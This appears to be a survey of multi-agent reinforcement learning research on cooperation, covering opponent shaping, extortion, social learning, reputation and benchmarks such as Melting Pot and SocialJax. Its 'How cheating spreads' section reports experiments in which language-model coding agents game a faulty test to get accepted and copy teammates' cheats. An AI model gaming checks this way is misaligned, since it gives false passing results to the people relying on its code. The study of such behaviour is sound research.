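In the Coin Game, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80 percent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. A matching coin adds 1 to the pair's total and a mismatched one subtracts 1, so at 80 percent each agent averages 0.3 points for each coin the pair picks up, out of a possible 0.5.

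### Reciprocity without shaping

Lerer and Peysakhovich had already produced cooperation in the Coin Game by building reciprocity into the agent. Their strategy, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), works as follows:

1. Before play, train one pair of policies on the sum of both players' rewards and another pair on each player's own reward. The first pair learns to cooperate and the second to defect.
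2. Begin with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner departs from its own cooperative policy, simulate the game with and without that departure and record how much the partner gains from it.
3. When the accumulated gain passes a threshold, switch to the defecting policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained.
4. Return to the cooperative policy.

For instance, the partner gains 1 point by taking one of the agent's coins. It then earns 0.5 points less per coin under mutual greed than under mutual cooperation, so the punishment has to last for more than two coins to outweigh that gain.

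Judging the partner by its actions' effect on value turned out to be important. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared amTFT with the Grim strategy, which defects permanently once the partner takes any unexpected action. The last column shows how much better a partner does by always cooperating than by always defecting.

| Strategy | Score against a copy of itself | Score against a greedy player | Partner's gain from cooperating |
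|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 2 | −58 |
| Grim | 2 | 2 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | 33 |

There are often several equally good routes to a coin. Grim treats a harmless difference in route as defection, so it behaves almost exactly like a defector. amTFT estimates the gain from the same difference at about zero.

A selfish learner also learned to cooperate when paired with a fixed amTFT agent, but became greedy when paired with an unconditional cooperator or defector. Reciprocity can therefore influence a learner without anyone calculating the learner's updates. Unlike with LOLA, the designer supplies the cooperative policy and the rule for punishment. This limits where amTFT can be used, because it assumes that all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the rewards in the same way. That would not hold in Cleanup, where agents must settle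 who cleans. The simulations also require a lot of computation during play.

The status-quo loss requires neither simulated play nor a model of the partner. Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have each agent learn partly from an imagined episode in which both players repeat their last actions for κ steps. The imagined return is

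(1 − γ^κ)/(1 − γ) × r_{t−1} + γ^κ × R_t,

where r_{t−1} is the agent's last reward and R_t is its actual return from then on. With γ = 0.96 and κ = 10, the repeated steps count for about 8.4 times the last reward. In the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, an exploited player gets −3, so the imagined steps cost it about 25, compared with 17 for continued mutual defection. It therefore quickly stops cooperating with an exploiter. Badjatiya and colleagues argue that exploitation then becomes rare, leaving agents to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and that they learn to prefer cooperation.

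The argument depends on how the victim reacts. An exploiter's last reward is 0, the best payoff in the game, so imagining the same outcome repeated gives it no reason to stop.

Over 20 runs of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the method reached almost perfect cooperation, with a reward of about −1.0 per round, compared with −1.2 for LOLA and −2.0 for selfish learners. In the Coin Game, the agents picked up almost only their own colour, but their task was easier than the one Foerster and colleagues' agents faced. A separate procedure had already extracted a cooperative policy and a selfish one from random play, so the agents only had to choose between the two at each step. When an agent trained against a player that always cooperated, it learned to exploit that player, so the method did not produce unconditional cooperators.

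### Access to the other agent's policy

LOLA's extra term contains the other agent's policy parameters and return, which a real agent would rarely know. Foerster and colleagues therefore estimated the parameters from the other agent's behaviour. In the Coin Game, using estimates reduced the share of matching coins from about 80 to about 60 percent, which lowered each agent's score from 0.3 to 0.1 points per coin. The agents still did better than naive learners.

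Later methods avoid the parameters altogether. *LOQA* (2024) assumes only that the other agent tends to choose actions it values highly, so an agent can influence its choices by changing those values. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced this idea to a simple formula. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the average for that situation. Where an ordinary learner would use its own advantage A¹_t, their agent uses

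A¹_t + βγ × (Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A¹_k) × A²_t,

where A²_t is the other agent's advantage and β sets the strength of the effect. The sum in brackets measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far.

Together with βγ, this sum acts as a weight on the partner's interests. It works like the weight w in the first section, except that it changes during play. If the partner has been exploiting the agent, the weight is negative and the formula favours actions that harm the partner. Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, LOLA's extra term also consists of products of the two agents' advantages.

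Their agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with copies of themselves and avoided exploitation by a player that always defects. (The paper gives the penalty for losing a coin as 3 instead of 2, which would lower the average under mutual greed from 0 to −0.25 per coin.) They also trained agents for a seven-player version of Harvest and tested five copies of an agent with two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a baseline exploiter scores 1, their agent scored 1.63 and the best alternative scored 0.94. The score comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run might do worse.

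*LOQA* and Advantage Alignment both warrant caution. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce earlier results with the original settings before holding a tournament. They could not do so for either method, and excluded both.

These methods still need information about the other agent. Advantage Alignment learns to estimate the other agent's value from that agent's rewards, so it needs access to those rewards during training, as an inequity-averse agent does.

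### Step sizes and looking ahead

LOLA also depends on η, the assumed size of the other agent's step. In the worked example, reciprocity grew only when η was above about 0.06. But the approximation in the second step of the derivation becomes less accurate when η is large.

Looking further ahead does not necessarily help. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) varied the number of updates that LOLA agents anticipate. Pairs of agents cooperated when they anticipated few updates, but their rewards fell when they anticipated many. When the researchers froze one of the far-sighted agents and trained a new naive learner against it, the learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, so the low rewards did not come from unconditional defection.

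Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to how the simulated partner changes with the number of updates. After a few updates, it is still close to the real partner, another LOLA agent that resists unfair treatment, but after many it becomes a naive learner that is easy to influence. Both agents then try to exploit their partner as if it were a naive learner. Adding a term based on the partner's current policy improved the results.

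Two LOLA agents always model each other slightly inaccurately, because each assumes that the other is naive. *LOQA* describes two earlier attempts to fix LOLA. COLA looks for update rules that stay consistent when both agents anticipate each other. SOS mixes LOLA with a more stable rule that has stronger convergence guarantees.

### Extortion

An agent that can shape a partner's learning can make the partner cooperate on unfair terms. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma in 2012 and called them extortion. With Meulemans and colleagues' payoffs, each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and when one player exploits the other, the exploiter gets 2 and the other gets −1. If a partner always cooperates and the extorter cooperates 60 percent of the time, the partner averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the extorter averages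 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. If the extorter punishes any defection, the partner does better to accept 0.2 than to fall back to 0.

Meulemans and colleagues found that agents aware of others' learning extorted naive learners. But when two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation until both cooperated. Cooperation also emerged in groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents, but not in groups of only learning-aware agents. An agent can profit by shaping how naive partners learn, which gives it a reason to stop always defecting, and learning-aware partners then make extortion unprofitable.

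COALA-PG, the method Meulemans and colleagues propose, does not use derivatives of the other agent's update. The agent's policy takes in a history that spans many episodes, so the agent can observe how a partner changes. A naive learner updates on a batch of B parallel games at once. Each action affects only about 1/B of that update, but the update then affects all B games, so COALA-PG credits an action with later rewards from the whole batch. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with the rule from an earlier method, M-FOS, which gives the current episode too much weight, the agents defected.

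They also tested COALA-PG in a two-player version of Cleanup, where agents can temporarily freeze each other. When paired with each other, learning-aware agents earned more, divided the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less than agents trained by the earlier methods. They got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than naive agents paired with agents trained by the other methods. The naive agent in Foerster and colleagues' experiment likewise earned more against LOLA than against another naive agent. So although extortion is unfair, an extorted agent may still be better off than it would be under mutual defection.

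Whether mutual extortion turns into cooperation depends on how the agents train. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER (the method from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*) had the two lowest scores against copies of themselves in Chicken. Both tended to drive straight ahead and crash. Lee and colleagues suggest that both methods had learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners.

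### Recent settings

Two studies from 2026 produce shaping behaviour without giving an agent its partner's parameters or learning rule during play. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* relies on in-context learning, in which a network adapts to what it has seen in the current episode without changing its parameters. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed player with random probabilities of cooperating, and was not told which kind of partner it faced.

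The agents learned to cooperate with each other, including when they used an ordinary actor-critic algorithm. They learned to defect against each other if they trained only with other learning agents or could see who their partner was, since they then had little need to work out a partner's strategy during play. A further experiment supported the same explanation as Meulemans and colleagues' work. A new agent learned to extort a frozen agent that still adapted within an episode, and when two such extorters trained together, they became cooperative.

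Lee and colleagues instead trained a neural network, DUOS, to serve as the update rule. It uses the moves in each match and the agent's own rewards to change the agent's policy. When DUOS played a naive learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the learner was cooperating in 92.9 percent of rounds by the end and DUOS in only 16.4 percent. When the researchers repeated the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in 14.1 percent of rounds. The learner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS's policy changed over time, not on the final policy alone. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4 percent of rounds.

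DUOS had the highest average score across five games but did not succeed at shaping in the Coin Game. There it learned a rule almost identical to ordinary policy-gradient learning and came third of five, behind SHAPER and M-FOS. Lee and colleagues blame the limited form of the rule, which could only rescale an ordinary update.

Researchers have also used opponent shaping outside these games. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies it to investment decisions, using a form of Advantage Alignment that sums all the other agents' advantages. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* extends it to language models trained by reinforcement learning, and builds on methods that learn from how a partner changes over many updates. LOLA is harder to use with these models because it relies on noisy higher-order derivatives and considers only the partner's next update.

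The in-context study argues that training with varied partners should be a practical way to get language models to cooperate, because they already adapt to what is in their context. Its evidence comes only from small networks playing the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The networks' ability to adapt also allowed other agents to extort them.

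## Learning by watching others

Social learning in its everyday sense means picking up a skill by watching others. It does not require agents to reward each other or to model how their partners learn. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) found in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learners are poor at it.

### Following experts to a goal

Goal Cycle is a game played on a 13-by-13 grid with three identical goal tiles. An agent earns a reward of 1 for the first goal it reaches and for each later goal it visits in the correct order, and it loses 1.5 each time it visits a goal out of order. The tiles don't show the order, so in each episode the agent has to find it by trial and error or by watching the two experts that share the grid. Agents turn from red to blue as they collect rewards and back to red after a mistake, so a newcomer can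 see which ones are doing well.

After its first goal, an agent that guesses has an even chance of choosing the right tile, so a guess earns (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25 on average. A skilled agent accepts this risk because one guess reveals the order, and it can then earn 1 per goal for the rest of the episode. An agent that keeps guessing loses reward, so it learns to stop after the first goal.

The experts could save it the guess, but an ordinary learner has no way to benefit from watching them. A policy-gradient learner changes its policy in the direction

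Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) × R_t,

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability of the action it took and R_t is the reward it collected afterwards. An agent that stops after one goal collects nothing more, so R_t is zero for the rest of the episode and the update is zero too, whatever the experts do in front of it. Q-learning has a similar problem, because without rewards all its estimates shrink toward zero. In all five training runs with PPO, agents beside experts stopped at the first goal, just as agents trained alone did.

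Ndousse and colleagues then gave the agent's network a second task of predicting the next image from the current one and the agent's action. The experts appear in these images, so the network can reduce its error by anticipating where they will go. The network can therefore learn from every step, even without a reward. The task does not reward copying, and an agent that loses reward by following another can learn to stop following it.

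With the prediction task, the newcomer ended up earning more than the experts in most runs, although some runs failed completely. The newcomer waited while an expert searched for the order and took the penalties, then followed the expert. Agents that had the prediction task but trained alone never got past the first goal, so the gain required both the task and the experts. When the experts were mediocre, newcomers still did better than agents trained alone, but they surpassed the experts in only one run in five.

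### New experts in new places

The researchers next placed the trained agents, without further training, with new experts in three unfamiliar settings: Goal Cycle with four goals, a grid divided into four rooms, and a maze. Four goals allow six cycles instead of two, and a first guess is worth about −0.67 on average.

Agents that learned to follow experts easily outperformed agents trained alone, and in some cases also the experts they had originally learned from. With four goals, those original experts scored far below zero because they kept visiting the goals in the wrong order. Agents trained to reproduce the original experts' recorded actions did even worse than those experts in all three settings. In the maze, learning to follow experts remained useful when two other agents moved at random, so these learners were not simply following whoever was nearby.

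The agents' skill at learning from others depended on how heavily exploration was penalized. When the researchers removed the penalty for wrong goals, agents had little reason to watch others, and in the four-goal game they performed much like the original experts.

Agents can also come to rely too heavily on following experts. After about 500,000 episodes, one agent's solo performance deteriorated for this reason. When the researchers switched it to a mixture of 75 percent solo episodes and 25 percent with experts, it could still follow experts, and it did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

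Goal Cycle is not a social dilemma, because the goals never run out and a follower takes nothing from the expert it follows. The results therefore show a gain in skill and exploration, but they are not evidence that watching others teaches an agent restraint. Waiting for others to explore could even create a dilemma, because if every agent waited, none would find the correct order of the goals. The newcomers in these experiments, however, always had experts to follow.

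The gain in skill has also been hard to repeat in a more complex world. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) placed new agents beside trained experts in a survival game similar to Minecraft, with 22 achievements to complete. Agents that could see the experts averaged 14.4 achievements per episode, or 15.4 with a version of the prediction task. Agents that could not see the experts also averaged 15.4. Ye and colleagues suggest that agents rarely stayed close enough to watch each other, though a bonus for staying close lowered their scores. However, the experts averaged only 15.8, so there was little left to learn from them. The agents did benefit from each other's work, since more than 90 percent of the time that an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it.

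### Whom to copy in a dilemma

A successful agent is a good one to copy in Goal Cycle, but may be the worst one to copy in a social dilemma. In the five-player public goods game, a lone free-rider earns more than any contributor, so an agent that copies the highest earner stops contributing.

People show the same pattern. *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior* (Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing, 2015) found that groups of people who tended to copy the majority cooperated considerably more in a social dilemma than groups who tended to copy the successful. It also matters whether success is measured for individuals or for groups. Theoretical work cited in *When groups attract* (2026) found that cooperation does best when individuals copy successful groups. In the public goods game, a group of contributors does better than a group of free-riders, so copying the more successful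 group favors contributing.

### Matching how helpful others are

An agent can also use what it sees to decide how cooperative to be. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two kinds of agents together. An innovator is an independent learner. An imitator also has an intrinsic reward for being as helpful as the innovator:

−(N_imitator − N_innovator)²,

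where N is a running total of how much an agent's actions have helped others, which they call niceness. Each past action loses 5 percent of its weight per step.

In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand. In Cleanup, an action scores 1 if it removes waste. In Harvest, eating an apple scores the number of other apples within two squares, up to three, so eating an isolated apple scores 0.

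Suppose the innovator's total in Cleanup is 4 and the imitator's is 1. The imitator's penalty, before scaling, is 9, and it falls to 4 if the imitator removes one more piece of waste. If the innovator stops cleaning, its total declines over time, and the imitator can reduce its penalty by stopping too. Because the imitator is penalized for not matching the innovator, even a selfish innovator has a reason to clean. In the public goods game, a player that contributes alone earns −0.6. If the other four players match whatever it does, it earns 1 by contributing and 0 by not contributing.

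In the other version, the imitator learns what counts as nice. A network estimates the imitator's future reward twice, first from the innovator's situation alone and then from both the situation and the innovator's action. The difference between the two estimates is the niceness of the action. The imitator needs to know what the innovator sees and does, but not its rewards. It then uses the same network to judge its own actions, which makes sense only if both agents have the same abilities and payoffs. Another term keeps the imitator's policy close to the innovator's, because the network's estimates are unreliable for actions the innovator rarely takes.

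Eccles and colleagues compared groups of one innovator and four imitators with groups of five selfish agents. In Cleanup, both versions of the mixed group achieved a much higher collective return and removed much more waste than the selfish group. In a typical episode with learned niceness, the innovator occasionally left the orchard to clean, and several imitators joined it.

In Harvest, selfish agents collected their apples, on average, 10 percent of the way through the episode, whereas a perfectly even harvest would average 50 percent. Groups with imitators also overharvested at first, but later recovered and achieved a higher return and a more sustainable harvest. Recovery in Perolat and colleagues' experiment depended on agents removing each other from the game, but the beam here only imposed fines, so every agent stayed in play. The hand-written measure worked better and faster than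 the learned one, as might be expected, since the designer had already defined cooperation.

Copying the innovator's actions was not enough to solve the dilemma. When Eccles and colleagues kept only the term that pulls the imitator's policy toward the innovator's, groups in Cleanup did no better than selfish ones. Such copying develops over many episodes, so imitators don't respond within an episode when the innovator starts to free-ride. Rewarding imitators for matching niceness often worked without that term, but less consistently than with it.

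The selfish innovators cooperated only while the agents around them reciprocated. When the researchers put several copies of a trained innovator together in Cleanup and continued training without imitators, cleaning and collective reward quickly fell. In the experiments with imitators, four of the five agents had been designed to reciprocate.

In a two-player Coin Game, imitators also did better than selfish learners but did not reach the near-perfect cooperation of amTFT, which switches between a cooperative policy and a defecting one. Eccles and colleagues attribute the gap to a complete switch being clearer than a gradual change, and so easier for a partner to learn from.

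### Reputation and gossip

An imitator responds to what it has seen for itself. With gossip, where agents average their opinions with those of others, an agent's conduct can also affect how it stands with agents that did not see it. The fixed rules that Wu's ten agents use to judge each other in Harvest are:

- An agent loses standing with an observer by eating one of the last two apples in the observer's view, and gains standing by being next to one and leaving it.
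- If the observer can see no apples at all, every agent in view loses standing.
- An agent loses standing by firing the time-out beam at an agent with a good reputation. Firing at one with a bad reputation costs nothing.

The reputation that counts toward an agent's reward is the recent average of the whole group's opinions of it, from −1 to 1. Each agent also sees others in different colours depending on its opinion of them.

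Without reputation, the average return per agent peaked at about 67 apples, then fell to about 50 as the agents learned to strip the field. With reputation, it rose above 110 whether agents shared opinions with everyone, only with those nearby, or with nobody, so most of the improvement came from the reputation reward rather than gossip. Gossip did make the harvest more sustainable and the results more consistent between runs.

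The reputation reward gives an agent with a perfect reputation 1 at every step, as much as eating an apple each time. Wu also tested a Prisoner's Dilemma in which 15 agents play in randomly chosen groups of five. Agents defected without reputation but cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds with it. Defecting earned an agent 1 more per round, but the difference between the worst and best reputation was worth 2, so cooperating may simply have earned many agents more. How far opinions spread made little difference in this game, probably because each agent met most of the others directly within a few rounds.

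When everyone shared opinions in Harvest, the agents collected the most apples but divided them less equally than under the other reputation rules. Wu suggests that the whole group then targeted an agent with a bad reputation, repeatedly removing it from play and giving it little chance to recover. Sharing only with nearby agents kept most of the gains without this inequality. All these results assume that agents report their opinions truthfully.

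### How cheating spreads

Agents can learn bad behavior from each other as well as good. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 20,111 agents were language models working on programming problems. Their parameters never changed, so anything they learned from each other came from what they read during the task.

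Each problem included a visible test with a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore either reported the fault or submitted code that failed the test, while a cheating agent made the test pass. Teams shared a record of the code their members had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

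This is not a social dilemma either, because cheating harms whoever relies on the code, not the cheating agent's teammates.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams of 4 and 16, 94 percent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. These teams produced their own records, so part of the gap may be due to differences between the problems, since a problem that led agents to cheat in the first round would probably do so again in the next. In later experiments, Vaid avoided this by choosing what the record contained. The table shows the share of agents that cheated in one of these later experiments.

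| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example was enough to cause a large increase in cheating in all three models. It did not affect Claude Opus 5.5 this way, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The ranking of models may depend on the setting. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found that cheating passes between coding agents, but in their tests Claude Opus 4.7 copied it often and GPT-5.5 almost never did.

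Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission, or may simply show agents a method that works. There is evidence for both. Telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, without showing them any cheat, raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent, but permission alone cannot explain why copying stayed that high. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway.

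The effect partly carried over to a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39 percent against 32 percent).

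Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Copying doesn't explain all of this cheating, because in a separate test 14 percent of agents cheated when all six teammates they saw were honest and had failed. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

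Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings about the faulty test. In the networks, cheating reached 12 percent after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30 percent without them. In teams, the timing of the warnings mattered. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one that the record had already marked as accepted.

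## Later benchmarks and language-model agents

Most of the experiments so far scored agents with the same partners and on the same map as in training. Agents that learn together can come to rely on each other's habits. A pair of LIO agents does well in Cleanup because one cleans while the other eats and rewards it for cleaning, but their joint score does not show how either would do with an unfamiliar partner or a copy of itself. Newer benchmarks change the partners, the rules or both. Some also test language models, which can play these games from a written description without being trained on them.

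### Melting Pot and unfamiliar partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, a suite of test scenarios that each combine a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the physical world, with its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of previously trained agents, called bots. The agents being tested, called the focal population, can train in the substrate for any length of time, but they first meet the bots during the test, when they can no longer learn.

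The score is the average return of the focal players, leaving out the bots. In each scenario, the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. The first version had 21 substrates and more than 80 scenarios, which came in three modes:

- In resident mode, focal players outnumber bots. This tests whether a group's cooperation survives contact with a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, bots outnumber focal players. This often tests whether newcomers can pick up the local conventions.
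- In universalization mode, there are no bots, and copies of one trained agent fill every place.

The designers train each bot by rewarding it for a chosen event, such as removing waste, and sometimes use simple code to switch it between several learned behaviours. One bot in Cleanup cleans only while other players are cleaning.

The test picks each focal player at random from the trained group, so a group cannot depend on a fixed division of labour. In Hughes and colleagues' experiment with guilty agents, two of the five agents consistently cleared large amounts of waste. If a test picked five players independently from such a group, it would include neither of them about 8 percent of the time, and five copies of one of the other agents might grow no apples. Leibo and colleagues penalised specialists because they wanted agents that take on roles in response to what others are doing.

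They trained three algorithms, each in a selfish version that maximised its own reward and a prosocial version in which agents shared their rewards. Overall, the prosocial versions scored lower. Sharing makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its actions helped, and lets an idle agent earn as much as a busy one. Prosocial agents had also met only other cooperators in training, so defectors in the test could exploit them. In an eight-player Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial versions did about as well as their selfish counterparts when each played with its training partners, but scored closer to random play with the bots.

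This seems to conflict with Peysakhovich and Lerer's finding that a prosocial agent earns more in a Stag Hunt. But in their experiments the partner was also learning, so an agent that hunted could lead its partner to hunt too. The bots in Melting Pot do not learn, so an agent that keeps hunting beside a committed forager loses.

In Cleanup, only the prosocial versions did significantly better than random play. Leibo and colleagues also trained selfish agents directly on the test scenarios to estimate an upper limit on performance. Even these agents did not always get the best score in Cleanup and the open version of Harvest, where selfish play ruins the resource that the score depends on.

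The score also has a weakness as a measure of cooperation, because it ignores the bots' payoffs. Suppose an agent visits four bots that always contribute in the five-player public goods game. It earns 1 if it contributes and 1.6 if it does not, so free-riding raises its score while lowering each bot's payoff from 1 to 0.6. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the bots' returns as well. On average, the bots earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones.

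*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. It also added roles, so that players in the same game can have different views and actions.

### What the contest entries were good at

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues) describes a 2023 competition to build agents that can cooperate with new partners. Twenty-three teams took part, and the organisers tested the final entries on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results in *Beyond the high score*. On a scale where 1 matches the best of the earlier baselines, the 26 entries averaged about 1.2. But the winning entry followed rules that its designers had written for each game, rather than learning its behaviour.

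Tešić and colleagues asked whether high scores came from an ability to cooperate. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social demands it makes, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven demands that were associated with lower scores. For each entry, they estimated an ability θ for every demand and a single base chance ρ. The predicted score is the product of seven numbers, one for each demand, which is θ if the scenario makes that demand and ρ if it does not. For example, if a scenario demands only reciprocity, the predicted score is θ for reciprocity multiplied by ρ six times.

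The highest-scoring entries had the highest base chances, while some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity and convention following. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the highest scorers may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

The evidence may have a more innocent explanation, which they also mention. Because ρ appears so often in the product, an entry that is simply good at moving around and collecting things will also have a high base chance. Some demands appeared in only a handful of scenarios, so the estimates of the matching abilities are imprecise. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* takes a more direct approach by comparing the top 12 teams' returns with the bots', and uses the comparison to argue for additional measures of cooperation.

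*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. In its tests, which include a 2024 contest, agents meet unfamiliar partners in simulations written in ordinary language. Agents score well by finding opportunities for mutual gain.

### SocialJax: nine games in one implementation

Training agents in Melting Pot can take more than 1,000 processors, which many researchers don't have access to. *SocialJax* rebuilds some of the same games to run on graphics processors. A billion steps of the Coin Game take about 3 hours in SocialJax, compared with an estimated 150 hours in Melting Pot using the faster of two standard libraries.

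The suite includes the Coin Game, Cleanup, three Harvest maps and a version of the mushroom game with two more colours. Eating a blue mushroom gives a reward of 3 to the other players and nothing to the eater, while an orange one costs everyone 0.2. The other three games work as follows:

- In Coop Mining, a player can mine iron alone for a reward of 1. Gold pays 8 to each miner, but only if two to four players mine it within three steps of each other.
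- In Gift Refinement, players collect tokens worth 1 each. Giving a token away turns it into three, and the recipient can triple those once more by giving them away in turn. A token can therefore become nine, but only if the recipient also gives.
- In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, players collect tokens for cooperating and for defecting. When two of them meet, the mix of tokens each one holds determines its payoff.

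Earlier papers used different maps, group sizes and algorithms, so their scores are hard to compare. *SocialJax* tests several kinds of agents in the same implementation. In the table, independent learners receive only their own reward, while agents with a common reward all receive the group's total. "Half weight" agents exchange rewards so that each values another agent's reward half as much as its own. The altruists use McKee and colleagues' social value orientation with a target angle of 90°.

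| Game | Independent learners | Half weight on others | Common reward | Altruists (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 39 | 162 | 164 | 162 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 283 | 420 | 255 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 311 | 338 | 310 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 292 | 342 | 234 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,780 | 970 | 1,411 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 741 | 726 | 648 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 415 | 398 | 401 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 299 | 505 | 228 |
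| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 260 | 227 | 53 |

Independent learners did worse than agents with a common reward in every game, but the best amount of reward sharing varied. In Cleanup, agents that gave others' rewards half weight earned almost twice as much as agents with a common reward, although their results varied widely between runs. *SocialJax* attributes the gap to the credit assignment problem, because an agent with a common reward struggles to learn which of its own actions mattered. In Gift Refinement, by contrast, any remaining self-interest lowered the return substantially.

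The altruists did well in most games but earned less than independent learners in the Arena. *SocialJax* also tested a target of 0°, which it calls individualistic. An agent with this target loses utility when others earn anything, so it is not an independent learner. In the mushroom game, these agents earned about 6, while independent learners earned 232. An experiment that uses the 0° setting as its selfish baseline can therefore exaggerate the benefit of social preferences. This may apply to McKee and colleagues' comparison, which uses the same formula.

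*SocialJax* uses Schelling diagrams to check that all nine games are social dilemmas. In Cleanup, Coop Mining and the Arena, the main motive to defect was greed. Apples grew in Cleanup only when at least three of the seven agents cooperated, and beyond that point a defector could eat without cleaning. In the other six games, fear was a motive to defect, but an agent did better by cooperating if everyone else cooperated.

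For the Coin Game, this contradicts the payoffs calculated earlier. Against a cooperative partner, a greedy player earns 0.75 points per coin and a cooperative player earns only 0.5. The defectors in the diagram were independent learners that had trained alongside other defectors, and they may have been less efficient collectors. Coop Mining has a similar mismatch. *SocialJax* classifies it as a Stag Hunt, which has no greed by definition, yet cooperators in the diagram left the iron to defectors, who earned more as a result.

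*SocialJax* greatly reduces the computing time needed to run Melting Pot's games. The scores in the table come from agents that trained together, so they do not show how well agents do with players they did not train with, which Melting Pot tests.

### Language models in Cleanup and Harvest

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early test of language models in a commons. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: groups of language-model agents often depleted the shared resource. It also lists a later study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), which reports that models trained to reason become free-riders in public goods games. The models in *CoopEval*, however, did much better once they could agree on contracts.

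Guo and colleagues tested eight recent models in OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest, which add hidden rules to the original games. In OpenCleanup, a tool works only if an agent picks up two basic tools in the right order. Seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs of the four basic tools each have a different cleaning effect, which gives 57,657,600 possible sets of rules. In OpenHarvest, apples come in five colours and three stages of ripeness, and hidden rules determine how much reward each kind gives and how quickly it grows back.

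A team of five agents plays five trials of up to 400 steps each, with the same map and rules throughout. The agents cannot talk to each other, and each sees only the area around itself. They adapt through text while the model's weights stay fixed, unlike the weights of independent learners or of language models trained by opponent shaping. A program records the effects of each agent's actions, and the agent writes notes about how to play. After each trial, the agent condenses its notes into a short list of lessons for the next one.

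The agents found many of the hidden rules. In the first trial of OpenCleanup, most teams needed 60 to 70 steps to clear their first piece of waste, but in later trials most needed 10 to 25. Almost every model's return rose from the first trial to the second, but several models' returns then gradually fell back.

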